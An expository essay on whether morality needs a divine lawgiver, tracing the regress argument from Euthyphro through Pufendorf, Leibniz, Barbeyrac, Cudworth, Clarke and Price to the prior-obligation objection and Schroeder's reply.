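# Does Morality Need a Divine Lawgiver? The Regress Argument and Its Critics

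## What the dispute is about, and how the regress arises

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. It differs from normative ethics, which asks what people ought to do. One of its oldest questions is whether moral truths depend on God. Historically, God has been the most popular answer to where such truths come from, as Heathwood notes in *Could Morality Have a Source?* (2012). Other philosophers have pointed to human nature, agreements between people, or reason, and some, including Heathwood, think that morality has no source.

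Comparing morality with law shows why the divine answer appeals to people. A US citizen who earns more than a small amount must file a tax return, and nobody finds this duty mysterious, because a legislature with the authority to make laws created it. Moral duties seem to bind people in a similar way, so perhaps they too need an authority behind them, and God looks like the best candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Arguments for the Existence of God* presents this as an argument that anyone can follow without philosophical training.

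Another argument for the same conclusion starts from human choice. If people choose their own values, each value needs another to justify it, and so on until something unchosen ends the series. Between 1943 and 1982, several writers used this regress to argue for a lawgiver. Their critics reply that one can also ask what justifies the lawgiver's authority, or that something other than God can end the series.

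### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks "Does morality need religion?" may want to know whether people need religion to behave well. That is an empirical question, which a researcher would answer by comparing how believers and unbelievers treat others. The result would leave open whether God exists and whether anything is really right or wrong, since a false belief could make people kinder.

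The question may instead be whether people need religion to know right from wrong. Someone who thinks that all duties come from God can still say no. Moral Apologetics' *Thinking Matters Talk*, which defends such a view, compares moral knowledge with eyesight. People could tell a lit room from a dark one centuries before anyone had a theory of light. In the same way, they can know that lying is wrong without knowing that God forbids it.

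The remaining question is whether moral truths depend on God. If it is wrong to break a promise, for example, would it still be wrong if there were no God? Heathwood sets aside the history of our moral codes and how anyone knows moral facts, and asks only what makes moral truths true. Wainwright and Jeffrey, in *Morality and Religion*, likewise distinguish the "ontological" ties between religion and morality from the "epistemic" ones, although they think many religious views make both ties closer than secular thinkers suppose.

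The argument over a divine lawgiver concerns only the question about truth. A defender of the lawgiver can therefore accept the familiar retort that plenty of atheists are decent people, and know perfectly well what decency requires, without giving up the position.

### The vocabulary

"In virtue of" is the everyday phrase for what philosophers call grounding, the non-causal relation in which one fact holds because another does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) gives the example of truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. On this occasion, their striking consists in picketing. Earlier events, such as the employer's handling of pay deductions and benefits, caused the strike, rather than the picketing.

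A brute fact is a fact that no other fact explains. If there is no reason why there is something rather than nothing, then the existence of something is a brute fact. Some philosophers deny that there are any brute facts. They hold the principle of sufficient reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* describes an unrestricted form of this principle, which requires an explanation for every fact.

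Supervenience is a weaker relation than grounding. The moral supervenes on the non-moral if two things cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the case of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second act could not be innocent if it matched the first in the sum, the method, the customers' trust in the manager and every consequence. Supervenience means that the moral and non-moral facts go together, but it leaves open why they do.

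Heathwood defines moral realism as the view that some things have moral properties and do not have them in virtue of anyone's attitudes or practices. As Dancy (2011) says in *Moral realism*, people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is, any more than they can make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is. Some philosophers use the term more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) requires only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Most parties to the present dispute could call themselves realists in that sense, so the stricter definition is more useful here.

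Constructivism is the rival view that the attitudes, choices or reasoning of real or idealised agents determine what is morally true. A contractarian, for example, may hold that breaking promises is wrong because rational people would agree to rules that forbid it. A sentimentalist may hold that it is wrong because people tend to disapprove of it.

Theological voluntarism is the view that some or all moral statuses depend on what God wills or commands. Its most common form is divine command theory, according to which stealing is wrong because God has commanded people not to steal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002), some voluntarists prefer to appeal to what God wants or intends, whether or not God has issued a command.

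Heathwood counts most God-based theories, including voluntarism, as a kind of constructivism, because they make moral truth depend on someone's attitudes, namely God's. One exception is the philosopher Robert Adams's account, on which things are good by resembling God. Heathwood classes this as realism about goodness. Voluntarists can still consistently call morality objective, because both sides in this dispute usually take that to mean that moral truths hold whatever any *human being* thinks, wants or chooses. Moral truths that depend on God's commands meet that standard but not the realist's, which rules out dependence on anyone's attitudes. So a proof that morality is objective in the usual sense would not decide between the realist and the voluntarist.

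### "We ought to obey God" and "to be obligatory is to be what God commands"

The sentence "morality depends on God's commands" has two readings, and a good deal turns on which one a speaker has in mind.

On the normative reading, there is one supreme obligation, to obey God, and all other duties follow from it once God has issued commands. This is a claim about what people ought to do, like the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example that privates ought to obey their lieutenants. That would stay true even if the army had no lieutenants for a while. An atheist could therefore accept the normative reading while denying that God exists.

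On the metaethical reading, what it is for an act to be obligatory is for God to command it. An atheist can accept the definition of "sin" as an offence against God and conclude that there are no sins. Someone who holds the metaethical view can likewise believe that nothing is obligatory, because there is no God or because God has commanded nothing. The normative view does not allow this, since anyone who holds it already accepts at least one obligation. Most writers on the subject rely on this contrast, but Heathwood rejects it and treats the metaethical claim as one more moral claim.

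### A promise to drive to the airport

Heathwood's working example is a promise to drive a friend to the airport. Suppose the morning comes and the woman who made the promise would rather stay in bed. Why should she go?

Suppose a woman thinks she ought to do something because she promised last week to do it. Her promise is a fact about what she said, and that fact alone doesn't establish that she ought to do anything. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on realism puts it this way: no "ought" follows from an "is" without the help of another "ought". Her argument therefore needs the extra premise that people ought to keep their promises. She might defend that premise by saying that others rely on promises, and that one ought not to let down people who rely on one. She might defend this in turn by saying that one ought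 to respect other people's plans. Each answer introduces a new "ought", and we can ask why that one holds too.

The regress changes slightly if she says that she has simply chosen to value loyalty above sleep. Her neighbour has chosen comfort, so to show that her ranking is better, and not merely hers, she needs a standard for ranking values, or a meta-value. She might propose that values that help people live together are better than values that do not. But she has chosen this standard too, and her neighbour has chosen a different one, which ranks values by how much freedom they leave him, so she now needs a further standard for choosing between the two.

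Three assumptions are enough to produce the series:

1. Every source of moral authority gets its authority from some source.
2. Only something that has moral authority can confer it.
3. Nothing gets its authority from itself, either directly or by way of other things.

If a single source has authority, then by (1) and (2) another source of authority lies behind it. By (3) this second source is new, so the same reasoning applies to it. The natural numbers have the same structure. Each has a successor, and the axioms of arithmetic prevent the series from looping back to an earlier number, so it never ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* uses the numbers to show that a regress can be harmless, but whether an endless moral series would be a defect is disputed.

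### Two kinds of "why"

"Why should I keep my promise?" can be a request for justification (why should I accept that I ought to?) or for explanation (what makes it true that I ought to?). For example, a citizen whose accountant tells her that she owes tax may be fully justified in believing it, but the statute is what makes it true.

In ethics, evidence and explanation can even run in opposite directions. The driver may be more sure that she ought to turn up this morning than of any general principle about promises, and so treat that verdict as evidence for the principle. But if the principle is correct, it explains the verdict.

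Each kind of question leads to its own regress. The driver who defends her values against her neighbour's faces a regress of justification, which concerns why anyone should believe that something is good. Aristotle was concerned with the other regress, which is about how anything gets to be good. He observed that some things are good because we desire them for the sake of something else that is good. If everything were good in this way, he thought, desire would be "futile and vain", so he concluded that there must be a highest good, which we desire for its own sake.

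Whether moral truths depend on God is a question about what explains them. But the version of the regress that begins with a person's choices starts as a demand for justification. Anyone who argues from it to a lawgiver must at some point move from justification to explanation.

### Where the series can go

Ancient sceptics had already listed the ways a chain of reasons for any belief can turn out. *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, by Sextus Empiricus, contains a set of argument patterns that a later writer credited to "Agrippa and his school". *The Regress Problem* singles out three of them, in which the chain runs on without end, goes round in a circle, or stops at a bare hypothesis. Much of the dispute about God depends on whether the stopping point was up to us, so it helps to separate the stopping points that were from those that were not.

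| Outcome | In the airport case | Who takes this exit |
|---|---|---|
| The series runs on forever | Behind every "ought" stands a further "ought" | Infinitists |
| It returns on itself | The verdict about this promise supports the principle, and the principle supports the verdict | Coherentists; some Kantian constructivists |
| It stops at a bare choice or concern | She cares about her friend and has no further reason for caring | Humean constructivists; others who trace all reasons to desires |
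| It stops at something unchosen | Keeping promises is simply right, or some natural fact makes it right, or rational agency requires it, or God commands it | Non-naturalist realists; naturalist realists; most Kantian constructivists; theological voluntarists |

Accepting all three assumptions leads to the endless series, which hardly anyone in ethics defends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on regresses says that it is hard to find explicit statements of any view on which moral status has no foundation.

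Those who let the series return on itself give up assumption (3), or its counterpart for justification. Many of them are answering the demand for justification, and they adjust particular judgments and general principles to each other until the whole set is coherent. The Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill goes further and holds that we can justify reason only by using reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes her procedure as "avowedly circular".

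"Bare choice" is a rough label. On Sharon Street's Humean constructivism, a person's reasons depend on the values they start with, which people mostly have without having chosen them. Her view belongs in this row because no further reason supports those starting values, and they could have been different. Alan Goldman, who traces reasons to desires, concedes in a passage Heathwood quotes that he can offer no reasons for having the fundamental concerns that we do. Contractarians are harder to place because the agreement they appeal to is a choice that idealised people would make, and nobody need actually have made it.

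A series can end in something unchosen in two ways. One is to give up assumption (1) and accept a moral truth that nothing further grounds. Non-naturalist realists, who hold that moral properties are of their own kind and can't be reduced to anything else, typically do this with principles such as the duty to keep promises, and normative voluntarists do it with the duty to obey God. The other is to give up assumption (2) and ground moral truths in something that is not itself a moral truth. Naturalist realists who reduce moral facts ground them in the sort of facts that the sciences study, Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard in what it takes to be a rational agent at all, and metaethical voluntarists in God's commands. An argument that the series must end in something unchosen is therefore compatible with all these views, and the case for a lawgiver needs a further step to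 rule out the alternatives.

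## Before 1706: why a moral law was thought to need a lawgiver

Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, from the early fourth century BC, contains the classic argument against explaining morality by what gods want. Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over the death of a servant guilty of murder. The father tied up the servant, who died still bound before advice arrived about what to do with him. Euthyphro is sure that the gods approve of the prosecution, and Socrates asks him what piety is.

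Euthyphro first answers that the pious ("holy" in the Perseus digital library's English version) is what is dear to the gods. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, and that it must be mainly about right and wrong, since counting or weighing would settle most other disputes. The same act might please Zeus and anger Cronus, which would make it both pious and impious. So Euthyphro changes his answer to say that the pious is what *all* the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

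Euthyphro does not follow the question, so Socrates explains it by comparing being loved with being carried, led or seen. His argument runs as follows:

1. A carried thing is a carried thing because someone carries it. Nobody carries it because it is a carried thing. The same holds for things that people lead or see.
2. Love works the same way. What is dear to the gods is dear to them because they love it, and they do not love it because it is dear to them.
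3. The gods love the pious because it is pious, and it is not pious because they love it. Euthyphro grants this.
4. Suppose that "pious" and "dear to the gods" named the same thing. Then either could replace the other. By (3), the gods would love what is dear to them because it is dear to them, which contradicts (2). By (2), the pious would be pious because the gods love it, which contradicts (3).
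5. So being pious and being dear to the gods are different things.

Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to the pious, that the gods love it, but has not yet said what the pious is.

The swap in step 4 is open to doubt. Replacing one expression with another after "because" can turn a truth into a falsehood, even when both pick out the same thing. For example, to be a bachelor is to be an unmarried man, and a man is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man, but no man is a bachelor because he is a bachelor. But Socrates does not need the swap. If the gods' love explains why an act is pious, the act's piety cannot also explain why they love it, since each would then explain the other.

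That leaves step 3, which Euthyphro accepts without being given a reason. Someone who thinks that the gods' love makes acts pious will reject it, and the rest of the argument gives him no reason to change his mind. But he can no longer say that the gods love pious acts because they are pious.

### What God could have commanded

Monotheists inherited the question in a changed form. With only one God, they no longer had to account for gods who quarrelled, and the question became how what is right or just relates to what God wills. At the start of the eighteenth century, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote that everyone agrees that God wills only what is good and just. He asked whether God's will makes things good and just, or whether God wills them because they already are.

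Both answers, or "horns", are uncomfortable for a believer. If God commands honesty because honesty is right, then it was right before the command. God did not make that standard and cannot change it, and it would apparently hold even if God did not exist. If honesty is right because God commands it, its rightness cannot have been God's reason for commanding it, and it is hard to see why God could not have commanded lying instead. Calling God just would also seem to mean only that God does what God wills. Since 1973, voluntarists have restated their theory to avoid these results.

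The medieval voluntarist John Duns Scotus, who died in 1308, divided the Ten Commandments into two groups. He held that the duties to God, which come first, are self-evident and that God could not revoke them, although the particular day of worship is not fixed in this way. The duties to other people, such as the duty not to steal, fit very well with those first principles but do not follow from them, so God could have laid down others. William of Ockham, a voluntarist of the next generation, went further and held that God could command someone to hate God, since the idea involves no contradiction.

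The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) looked for a middle way. According to Olsthoorn's *Grotius and Pufendorf* (2019), Suárez thought that acts can be good or evil by nature, whatever God wills, but that a *law* binds people only if a superior has imposed it. This separates two roles a lawgiver might have, settling which acts are good and obliging people to do them. The seventeenth-century debate was mostly about the second.

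### Grotius's remark and the doctor's orders

In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius published *On the Law of War and Peace*, which derives natural law from human nature. Natural law is the moral law that people can discover by reason. In his account, people want to live peacefully with one another, and they can understand and follow general rules. Natural law requires what an orderly society needs and forbids what would destroy it. Grotius added that this would still hold if there were no God or if God took no interest in human affairs, though he thought it very wicked to grant either.

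Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, reads the remark as saying that people would have obligations even without God. Olsthoorn reads it more cautiously, as saying that natural law would keep "a degree of validity", but he agrees that Grotius did not need divine commands to explain obligation. For Grotius, a ruler's command can make an optional act obligatory, whereas natural law deals with acts that are obligatory or forbidden by their own nature. Grotius still thought that reason could prove God's existence.

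Thomas Hobbes in England and Samuel Pufendorf in Germany rejected this account of obligation. They agreed with Grotius that people can work out by reason how to live together in peace, but they denied that a good rule binds anyone merely because it is good. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that people improperly call such dictates of reason "laws", since they are only conclusions about what helps people survive, while a law is the word of someone with the right to command.

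Pufendorf's *The Whole Duty of Man According to the Law of Nature*, a student textbook of 1673, compares the rules that reason gives for living together with a doctor's instructions. A patient may follow the instructions because they are useful, but one who ignores them is only foolish, because the doctor has no authority to make laws for him. Pufendorf argues that the rules for living together have the force of law only if there is a God who governs the world and has commanded people to keep them.

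Hobbes and Pufendorf differed over where to find God's command. Hobbes held that the dictates of reason are properly laws in so far as God has legislated them in scripture. Pufendorf replied that people owe God obedience however he makes his will known, and that they can learn his will by reason alone.

### Pufendorf's account of obligation

The comparison with medicine rests on a theory about what the world contains. For Pufendorf, human actions considered as physical motions are morally indifferent. A shopkeeper and a thief can make the same movement to take a coin out of a till. The thief's action is theft because of who owns the coin, and nobody could discover that by inspecting the hand or the coin. Pufendorf calls ownership a "moral entity", along with obligations, rights, offices and prices. Intelligent beings add these to physical things by an act of will, to guide what people do.

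God imposes the most basic moral entities, and human beings impose many more through their laws and institutions. These human impositions should have a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pufendorf's Moral and Political Philosophy* gives Pufendorf's example of a frivolous one, the emperor Caligula's naming his horse a senator. Natural benefits and harms therefore still matter as reasons for imposing one rule rather than another, but an act's benefits, however great, do not make it a duty.

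In his longer treatise, *The Law of Nature and Nations* (1672), Pufendorf turns this into a short argument that Korsgaard quotes. An act is morally necessary or shameful because it conforms, or fails to conform, to some law. A law is "the bidding of a superior". So no act can be morally necessary or shameful until a superior has laid down a law.

According to Korsgaard, two such modern thinkers appealed to God because they had adopted the new scientific picture of nature as matter in motion. If values are not already in nature, someone has to put them there, and that someone must have authority over everyone if acts are to be right or wrong everywhere.

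Pufendorf calls obligation a moral bond, a kind of bridle on a person's liberty. He holds that only a being who could act otherwise, and who has a superior, can be obliged. If someone without a superior, such as God, always keeps a certain rule, he does so from "his own good pleasure" and not because he is obliged to.

Pufendorf argues that a superior must have both the strength to punish those who disobey, which produces fear, and just reasons for claiming to restrict their freedom as he sees fit, which produce reverence. Someone with only superior force may frighten another person into obeying for a while, but once the fear has passed, nothing stops that person from doing as he likes. Good reasons without force are not enough either, because people can ignore a person who has them with impunity unless a stronger party takes his side.

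Pufendorf allows two grounds for a just claim to obedience. The first is that the superior has done someone extraordinary good, plainly means him well, can look after him better than he can himself, and actually claims to govern him. This fits a creator who cares for his creatures. The second is that the person has voluntarily submitted to the superior's direction, as subjects do when they agree to obey a ruler.

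On this view, God's command does not make the content of morality arbitrary, because reason can work out what God must have commanded. Human beings are weak and depend on each other, but they are also greedy, proud and good at harming one another. They can survive only in society, and society can survive only if they keep certain rules. God made them this way and governs them, and whoever wills an end must also will the necessary means. So God wills that people keep those rules, the chief of which is that everyone should do what they can to preserve society.

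Korsgaard illustrates this division of labour with a university course. A philosophy department may require its students to take logic, and a good department does so because logic is useful to philosophers. A student elsewhere has the same reasons to study logic, but nobody requires her to. The requirement depends on the staff's authority, which they have partly because they can withhold the degree. Students can still take the course simply because it is required, rather than out of fear, and Hobbes and Pufendorf thought a good person obeys a moral law in the same way.

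In *The Law of Nature and Nations*, Pufendorf also argues that rational nature alone is not enough to ground natural law. If we define natural law as whatever agrees with rational nature, he says, we make reason the measure of itself, and our proofs of the law are circular. Leibniz soon accused Pufendorf's own theory of the same circularity.

### Leibniz's letter of 1706

Leibniz wrote his critique as a letter in 1706. According to *Leibniz's political metaphysics* (Hunter, 2009), the abbot Molanus had asked for it. A professor at Helmstedt printed the Latin text in 1709 without naming its author. Jean Barbeyrac, a Huguenot refugee who had translated Pufendorf into French, then split the letter into twenty paragraphs and answered each one. He dated his reply October 1716 and published it in 1718. Leibniz had died in November 1716, so the exchange went no further.

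Much of the letter concerns whether natural law should take account of the afterlife and of people's inner motives. Leibniz begins his discussion of the source of obligation with people who have no superior. If every duty comes from a superior's will, they have no duties. Yet a sovereign who robs and tortures his subjects, or makes war for no good reason, surely acts unjustly. Barbeyrac answers that everyone, including sovereigns, has a superior in God.

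That answers the objection about the tyrant, as Leibniz more or less expected. He still found the underlying principle shocking, mainly because of what it implied about God. People praise God for being just, and God has no superior, so his justice cannot come from a superior's will. God must act as he does because of his own excellent nature. Leibniz adds that the rules of justice are rules of equality and proportion, as fixed as those of arithmetic and geometry. God did not decide what justice is, any more than he decided that triangles have three sides. If he had, he could condemn an innocent person and make that just by willing it. Leibniz says that people who accept this conclusion confuse justice with independence. Nobody can punish God or call him to account, but that is not what makes his actions right.

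Barbeyrac concedes nearly all of this and says that Pufendorf never denied it. He agrees that God is just by nature and could not act otherwise, and that God could not have given human beings rules contrary to their nature without contradicting himself. On his reading, Pufendorf was speaking only of creatures who depend on a superior, and claimed that God's will is the direct reason *they* are obliged to be just. This reply meets the objection about condemning the innocent. But Barbeyrac also admits by it that justice exists apart from anyone's command, so he needs to explain why this justice does not bind human beings until God commands them to follow it.

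### Can the nature of things oblige anyone?

Barbeyrac offers two arguments. The first is that if one act is fairer or more fitting than another, people are committed only to recognising that it is. Their passions pull them towards the less fitting act, and the passions are as natural as reason, so Barbeyrac asks why people should follow reason instead. The long-term benefits of reasonable conduct do not make it a duty, because people are free to give up their own advantage. Someone who does so has been imprudent but has not yet broken a duty.

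The point about prudence counts against part of Leibniz's letter. In defending Grotius, Leibniz had said that people who care about their own survival and comfort must also care a good deal about others. His example was a gang of robbers, who are enemies to everyone else but have to keep certain obligations among themselves. Barbeyrac asks whether anyone thinks that the robbers share their loot equally out of conscience, or that they would not take more if they could. Leibniz had admitted that a law with only this basis would be "far from perfect". But he also appealed to the eternal rules of proportion, which are not rules of self-interest. Barbeyrac does little more in reply than assert that seeing that an act is unjust does not yet give someone a duty to avoid it.

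Barbeyrac's second argument is that reason, apart from the God who gave it to us, is just ourselves, and nobody can bind himself. A person who imposes a rule on himself can lift it whenever he wishes, so it never really constrained him. Barbeyrac compares such a person to a debtor who inherits his creditor's property, including the right to collect the debt. The debt disappears because, as the Roman philosopher Seneca put it, a debt requires two people.

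This argument works well against rules that people simply adopt. If a man keeps promises only because he has decided to, he can decide to stop. It works less well against Leibniz, who did not think that anyone adopts the rules of justice. A person uses her own reason to find out that seven and five make twelve, but she cannot release herself from the answer. If justice is like arithmetic, discovering it by our own reason does not give us the power to suspend it.

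### Force, reasons and the circle

Leibniz also attacked the two conditions that make someone a superior. A person may have good reasons to obey but do so only once the superior threatens him. If the reasons obliged him, they did so before the threat. If they did not, it is hard to see how a threat could create an obligation that outlasts it. Leibniz imagines that a Turkish doctor captures a sick Christian and forces him to take remedies that the patient already knew worked. He asks whether the patient, if he escapes, is more obliged to continue the treatment than he was before his capture.

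Barbeyrac calls the example irrelevant, since the man commands his prisoner as a captor, not as a doctor, and natural law requires the patient to take care of his health in either case. On the general point, he notes that Pufendorf wrote that people can ignore a powerless superior "with impunity", not that they can do so *with reason*. Just reasons give the superior the right to command, and force only makes his commands effective.

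This answers Leibniz, but it also changes Pufendorf's theory. If reasons alone confer the right to command, force no longer helps to explain obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pufendorf held that neither reasons nor force can create obligation separately, and Korsgaard likewise takes sanctions to be part of what gives a legislator authority. Barbeyrac admits that Pufendorf should have distinguished reasons from force more sharply.

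Leibniz's charge of circularity concerns the just reasons a superior must have for claiming obedience. Pufendorf derives all law and duty from the will of a superior, but a person counts as a superior only if he has such reasons. If a law makes the reasons just, some superior must already have willed that law, and we can ask what made *him* a superior. If their justice does not come from any superior's will, then Pufendorf was wrong to derive all justice from a superior's will.

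Barbeyrac's reply, printed with Pufendorf's textbook, treats human superiors and God differently. A king or a father has authority for reasons that some law of nature makes just, and that law binds because God wills it. God's own right to command rests on reasons whose justice is "immanent", so their force does not depend on anything else. On his account, God made us entirely and so can surely require us not to do everything we wish. Barbeyrac says that before people know of God, they find nothing great enough to deserve the submission of their will.

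That breaks the circle. Barbeyrac has given up one of the assumptions that generate the regress, that every source of authority gets its authority from some source. He has also given up the claim that all obligation comes from a command, because God's commands bind only if creatures already have a duty to obey their creator, and no command created that duty. Eighteenth-century critics turned this point into a general objection to theories of this kind. Barbeyrac is left with the normative reading of "morality depends on God's commands", on which the duty to obey God is basic.

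Leibniz could still ask why that duty is the only one that needs no command. Barbeyrac's reasons for it are that God made us, means us well and has our good in his power. These are reasons of gratitude and trust, which people also give when they say that someone ought to repay a kindness or keep a promise. If such reasons can bind a creature to its creator before any law exists, Barbeyrac needs a further argument that they cannot bind one person to another.

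## 1705 to 1758: the argument that a command cannot create the duty to obey it

Barbeyrac had to admit that God's commands bind only creatures who already ought to obey their creator. British philosophers used the same difficulty to argue against every form of voluntarism. Their argument, called the prior-obligation objection, is that if a command binds only someone who already has a duty to obey the commander, then commands cannot be the source of all duties. Schroeder (2005), in *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, thinks this objection is largely why theological voluntarism has lost ground among philosophers.

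Ralph Cudworth, a Cambridge philosopher, wrote the argument down first, but he died in 1688 and his book came out only in 1731. Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman, used a similar argument against Hobbes in lectures in 1705. Richard Price, a Welsh minister, took up the argument in 1758. Cudworth strongly influenced Price's main doctrines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Price*.

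### A law that tells people to obey the law

Cudworth's *A Treatise concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality* (1731) opens with a list of people who thought right and wrong are created rather than discovered. Some, such as Epicurus and Hobbes, traced justice to human agreements and laws. Others were theologians, Ockham among the first, who held that nothing is good or evil until God commands or forbids it. Cudworth says these theologians must accept that God could command perjury, or justly condemn an innocent creature to eternal torment. He names only one recent author who accepted this in print, Joannes Szydlovius, and commends him for his openness, since others held the same premises but hid the conclusion.

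Cudworth's first argument is that things are what they are by nature and not by anyone's will. God can create a triangular body, but not one without three angles. Likewise, God cannot make an act just without giving it the nature of justice. A voluntarist can accept this, because if being just consists in being what God commands, God gives an act that nature by commanding it.

Cudworth then considers the objection that some duties appear to come from will alone. An act that was neither required nor forbidden yesterday can become a duty today because God or a government has ordered it.

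Cudworth argues that laws require people to do something or threaten those who disobey, but do not decree that people shall be *obliged* to obey. He says that nobody ever based his whole authority on a law of that kind, which everyone would find absurd. It would be pointless if people already had a duty to obey the lawgiver, and if they had no such duty, they would not be obliged to obey this law either. He concludes that the obligation to obey laws is "Older than all Laws".

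Applied to God, and set out roughly as Schroeder reconstructs it, the argument runs:

1. If a man tells a stranger to bring him his slippers, she does not thereby acquire a duty to bring them. If God tells her to love her neighbour, she does.
2. So God's commands differ from the man's in some way. Call the difference authority.
3. God's authority seems to consist in the fact that she ought to do what God commands, whereas she has no duty to do what the man commands.
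4. According to the voluntarist, whenever someone ought to do something, that is because God has commanded it. So she ought to do what God commands because God has commanded her to do what he commands.
5. That command could not have created the duty. If she already ought to obey God, it adds nothing. If not, it is one more order that she has no duty to follow.
6. So the duty to obey God does not come from a command, and voluntarism is false.

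Step 5 applies one of the assumptions behind the regress, that nothing gets its authority from itself. The argument also depends on the word "because" in step 4. A voluntarist who said only that people's duties always match God's commands could add, without circularity, that God has also commanded obedience. The circle arises when he says that the commands explain the duties.

Cudworth gives two further reasons for thinking that authority comes before commands. First, only the will of a suitably qualified person obliges anyone. Second, even that person's commands bind only within limits, and an order to do something wrong in itself has no force. If will alone created duties, it is hard to see where these limits would come from.

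Cudworth still has to explain how a command can change what people ought to do, and he compares commands with promises. If a woman promises to do something she was free not to do, she now ought to do it, because natural justice always required people to keep their promises. Her promise brings one more act under that duty without altering right and wrong. A lawful command likewise brings an act under the standing duty to obey lawful authority. Cudworth concludes that the commander creates no "New Moral Entity", whereas Pufendorf thought that lawgivers do create such entities.

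A believer may still worry that standards of justice outside God's will would be independent of God. René Descartes had avoided that result by making everything depend on God's will, including the truths of geometry. He wrote that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles because God willed it. Cudworth objects that nobody could then know any mathematics except by revelation. He also thinks the worry rests on a mistake, because God's wisdom is as much God as God's will is. Justice can be independent of God's will and still belong to God's wisdom, which guides the will. Cudworth therefore aims the prior-obligation objection at one account of how morality depends on God, and does not offer it as a reason to leave God out of ethics.

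### Clarke on Hobbes's social contract

Clarke's lectures defend a similar view. Clarke's *Proposition I* (1706) argues that some kinds of conduct fit the relations between people, just as some numbers stand in certain proportions. For example, it is fitter to save an innocent man's life than to let him die, even if nobody has promised to save him. People ought to act on these relations whether or not God has commanded it or they will gain by it. One of these duties is to obey God, on whom creatures entirely depend.

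Hobbes had said that before people make agreements, or "compacts", nothing they do to each other is unjust. Clarke asks what then makes the compact binding. Suppose a man could have killed his neighbour on a whim yesterday without injustice, because no agreement forbade it. Today the two agree not to kill each other. If he breaks his word tomorrow, that will be unjust only if people already ought to keep their word. A further agreement to keep agreements would not help, for the reason Cudworth gave about laws.

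Hobbes did count the keeping of compacts among the laws of nature. Clarke replies that Hobbes has then admitted a duty that no compact created. He adds that the reason for this duty is that it helps to preserve everyone, which is equally a reason for kindness and fair dealing before any compact. If Hobbes denies any earlier duty, his compact offers people no security beyond the fear of punishment, which Clarke suspects was all Hobbes really meant.

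The stronger part of this argument is its claim that there must be one earlier duty. Accepting that duty does not commit us to all the others. Hobbes had a reason for treating them differently, which Clarke reports but does not accept. Hobbes held that the laws of nature always bind a person's conscience, but bind his outward conduct only when he can safely follow them. Someone who deals kindly with armed neighbours may be killed for it if no government restrains them, while keeping an agreement that a government enforces is much safer.

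Hobbes could also say that the laws of nature bind people because they are God's commands. Clarke therefore examines where Hobbes's God gets the right to command. Hobbes had based that right on irresistible power. He imagined two omnipotent beings, neither of whom would have to obey the other, and inferred that human beings are subject to God because they are weak. Clarke asks his readers to suppose that a being as malicious as the devil had absolute power and used it to make everyone as miserable as possible. If power gives right, that being's rule would be as just as God's.

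Clarke accepts part of the point about the two omnipotent beings. He agrees that a being who depended on nobody would have no duty to follow another's orders about morally indifferent matters, but he holds that no increase in power could release anyone from the duties to be just and honest, which God himself observes.

Another of Clarke's arguments is less effective. He says that if nothing is good or evil before there are laws, no law can be better than another, and legislators have no reason to make any. Pufendorf could agree that natural benefits guide the lawgiver but deny that they oblige anyone by themselves. Clarke's argument leaves open whether an act can be obligatory without a lawgiver.

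Korsgaard credits Clarke with the prior-obligation objection, but Schroeder is not sure that Clarke makes it. The passage about compacts comes in the middle of a long attack on Hobbes, and Clarke mainly argues that the difference between right and wrong is too obvious to deny. His question about compacts has the same form as Cudworth's question about laws, but Clarke does not develop it into a general argument about commands.

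### Price on power and authority

Price developed this argument. In the extracts published as *How Do We Know What's Right?*, he asks why one being's will should oblige people and another's should not, if mere will could oblige at all. He also asks why power would then differ from authority. He answers that will and laws have no effect without "natural and antecedent right", such as the rightness of obeying God.

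Like Cudworth, Price thinks that a command makes an act obligatory only by changing the agent's circumstances. No will can make an indifferent act a duty while everything about the act stays the same, just as no will can make two equal things unequal without altering one of them. Schroeder illustrates the view with two people who have each promised to meet a friend for lunch, one at Plato's Diner and the other at Ben's Chili Bowl. They ought to go to different restaurants, but on Price's view they have the same duty, which is to keep their promises. Their promises have only changed what they must do to fulfill that duty.

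Price also thinks the series of reasons ends in actions we approve of without being able to give any reason for them. Otherwise, he argues, there would be "an infinite progression of reasons and ends", and we could not approve of anything. He counts the duty to obey God as one of these stopping points, alongside duties such as gratitude.

Voluntarists had their own regress argument. A study question attached to Price's text quotes Martin Luther's argument that nothing can serve as a rule or reason for God's will. Luther says that anyone who looks for one is setting up another creator over God. But Price was asking why creatures ought to do as God wills. Even if nothing stands above God's will, it does not follow that creatures have a duty to obey it.

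### Two readings of one sentence

The objection seemed decisive to many people. Schroeder argues that, as it stands, it depends on an ambiguity in step 3. "She ought to do what God commands" can mean either of two things:

- **The conditional:** for any act, if God commands her to do it, then she ought to do it.
- **The standing duty:** there is already something she ought to do, namely, obey God.

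Suppose God has never commanded anything. The conditional could still be true even if nobody had any duties, but on the second reading everyone would have at least one duty.

The conditional is enough to distinguish God from the man who wants his slippers, because God's commands give people duties and the man's do not. "Authority" did not have to mean more than that. The conditional does not state that anyone ought to do anything, so it is not one of the duties that the voluntarist promised to explain, and he can use it in his explanations without circularity. Steps 4 and 5 form a circle only if authority consists in the standing duty, and that duty does not follow from the conditional.

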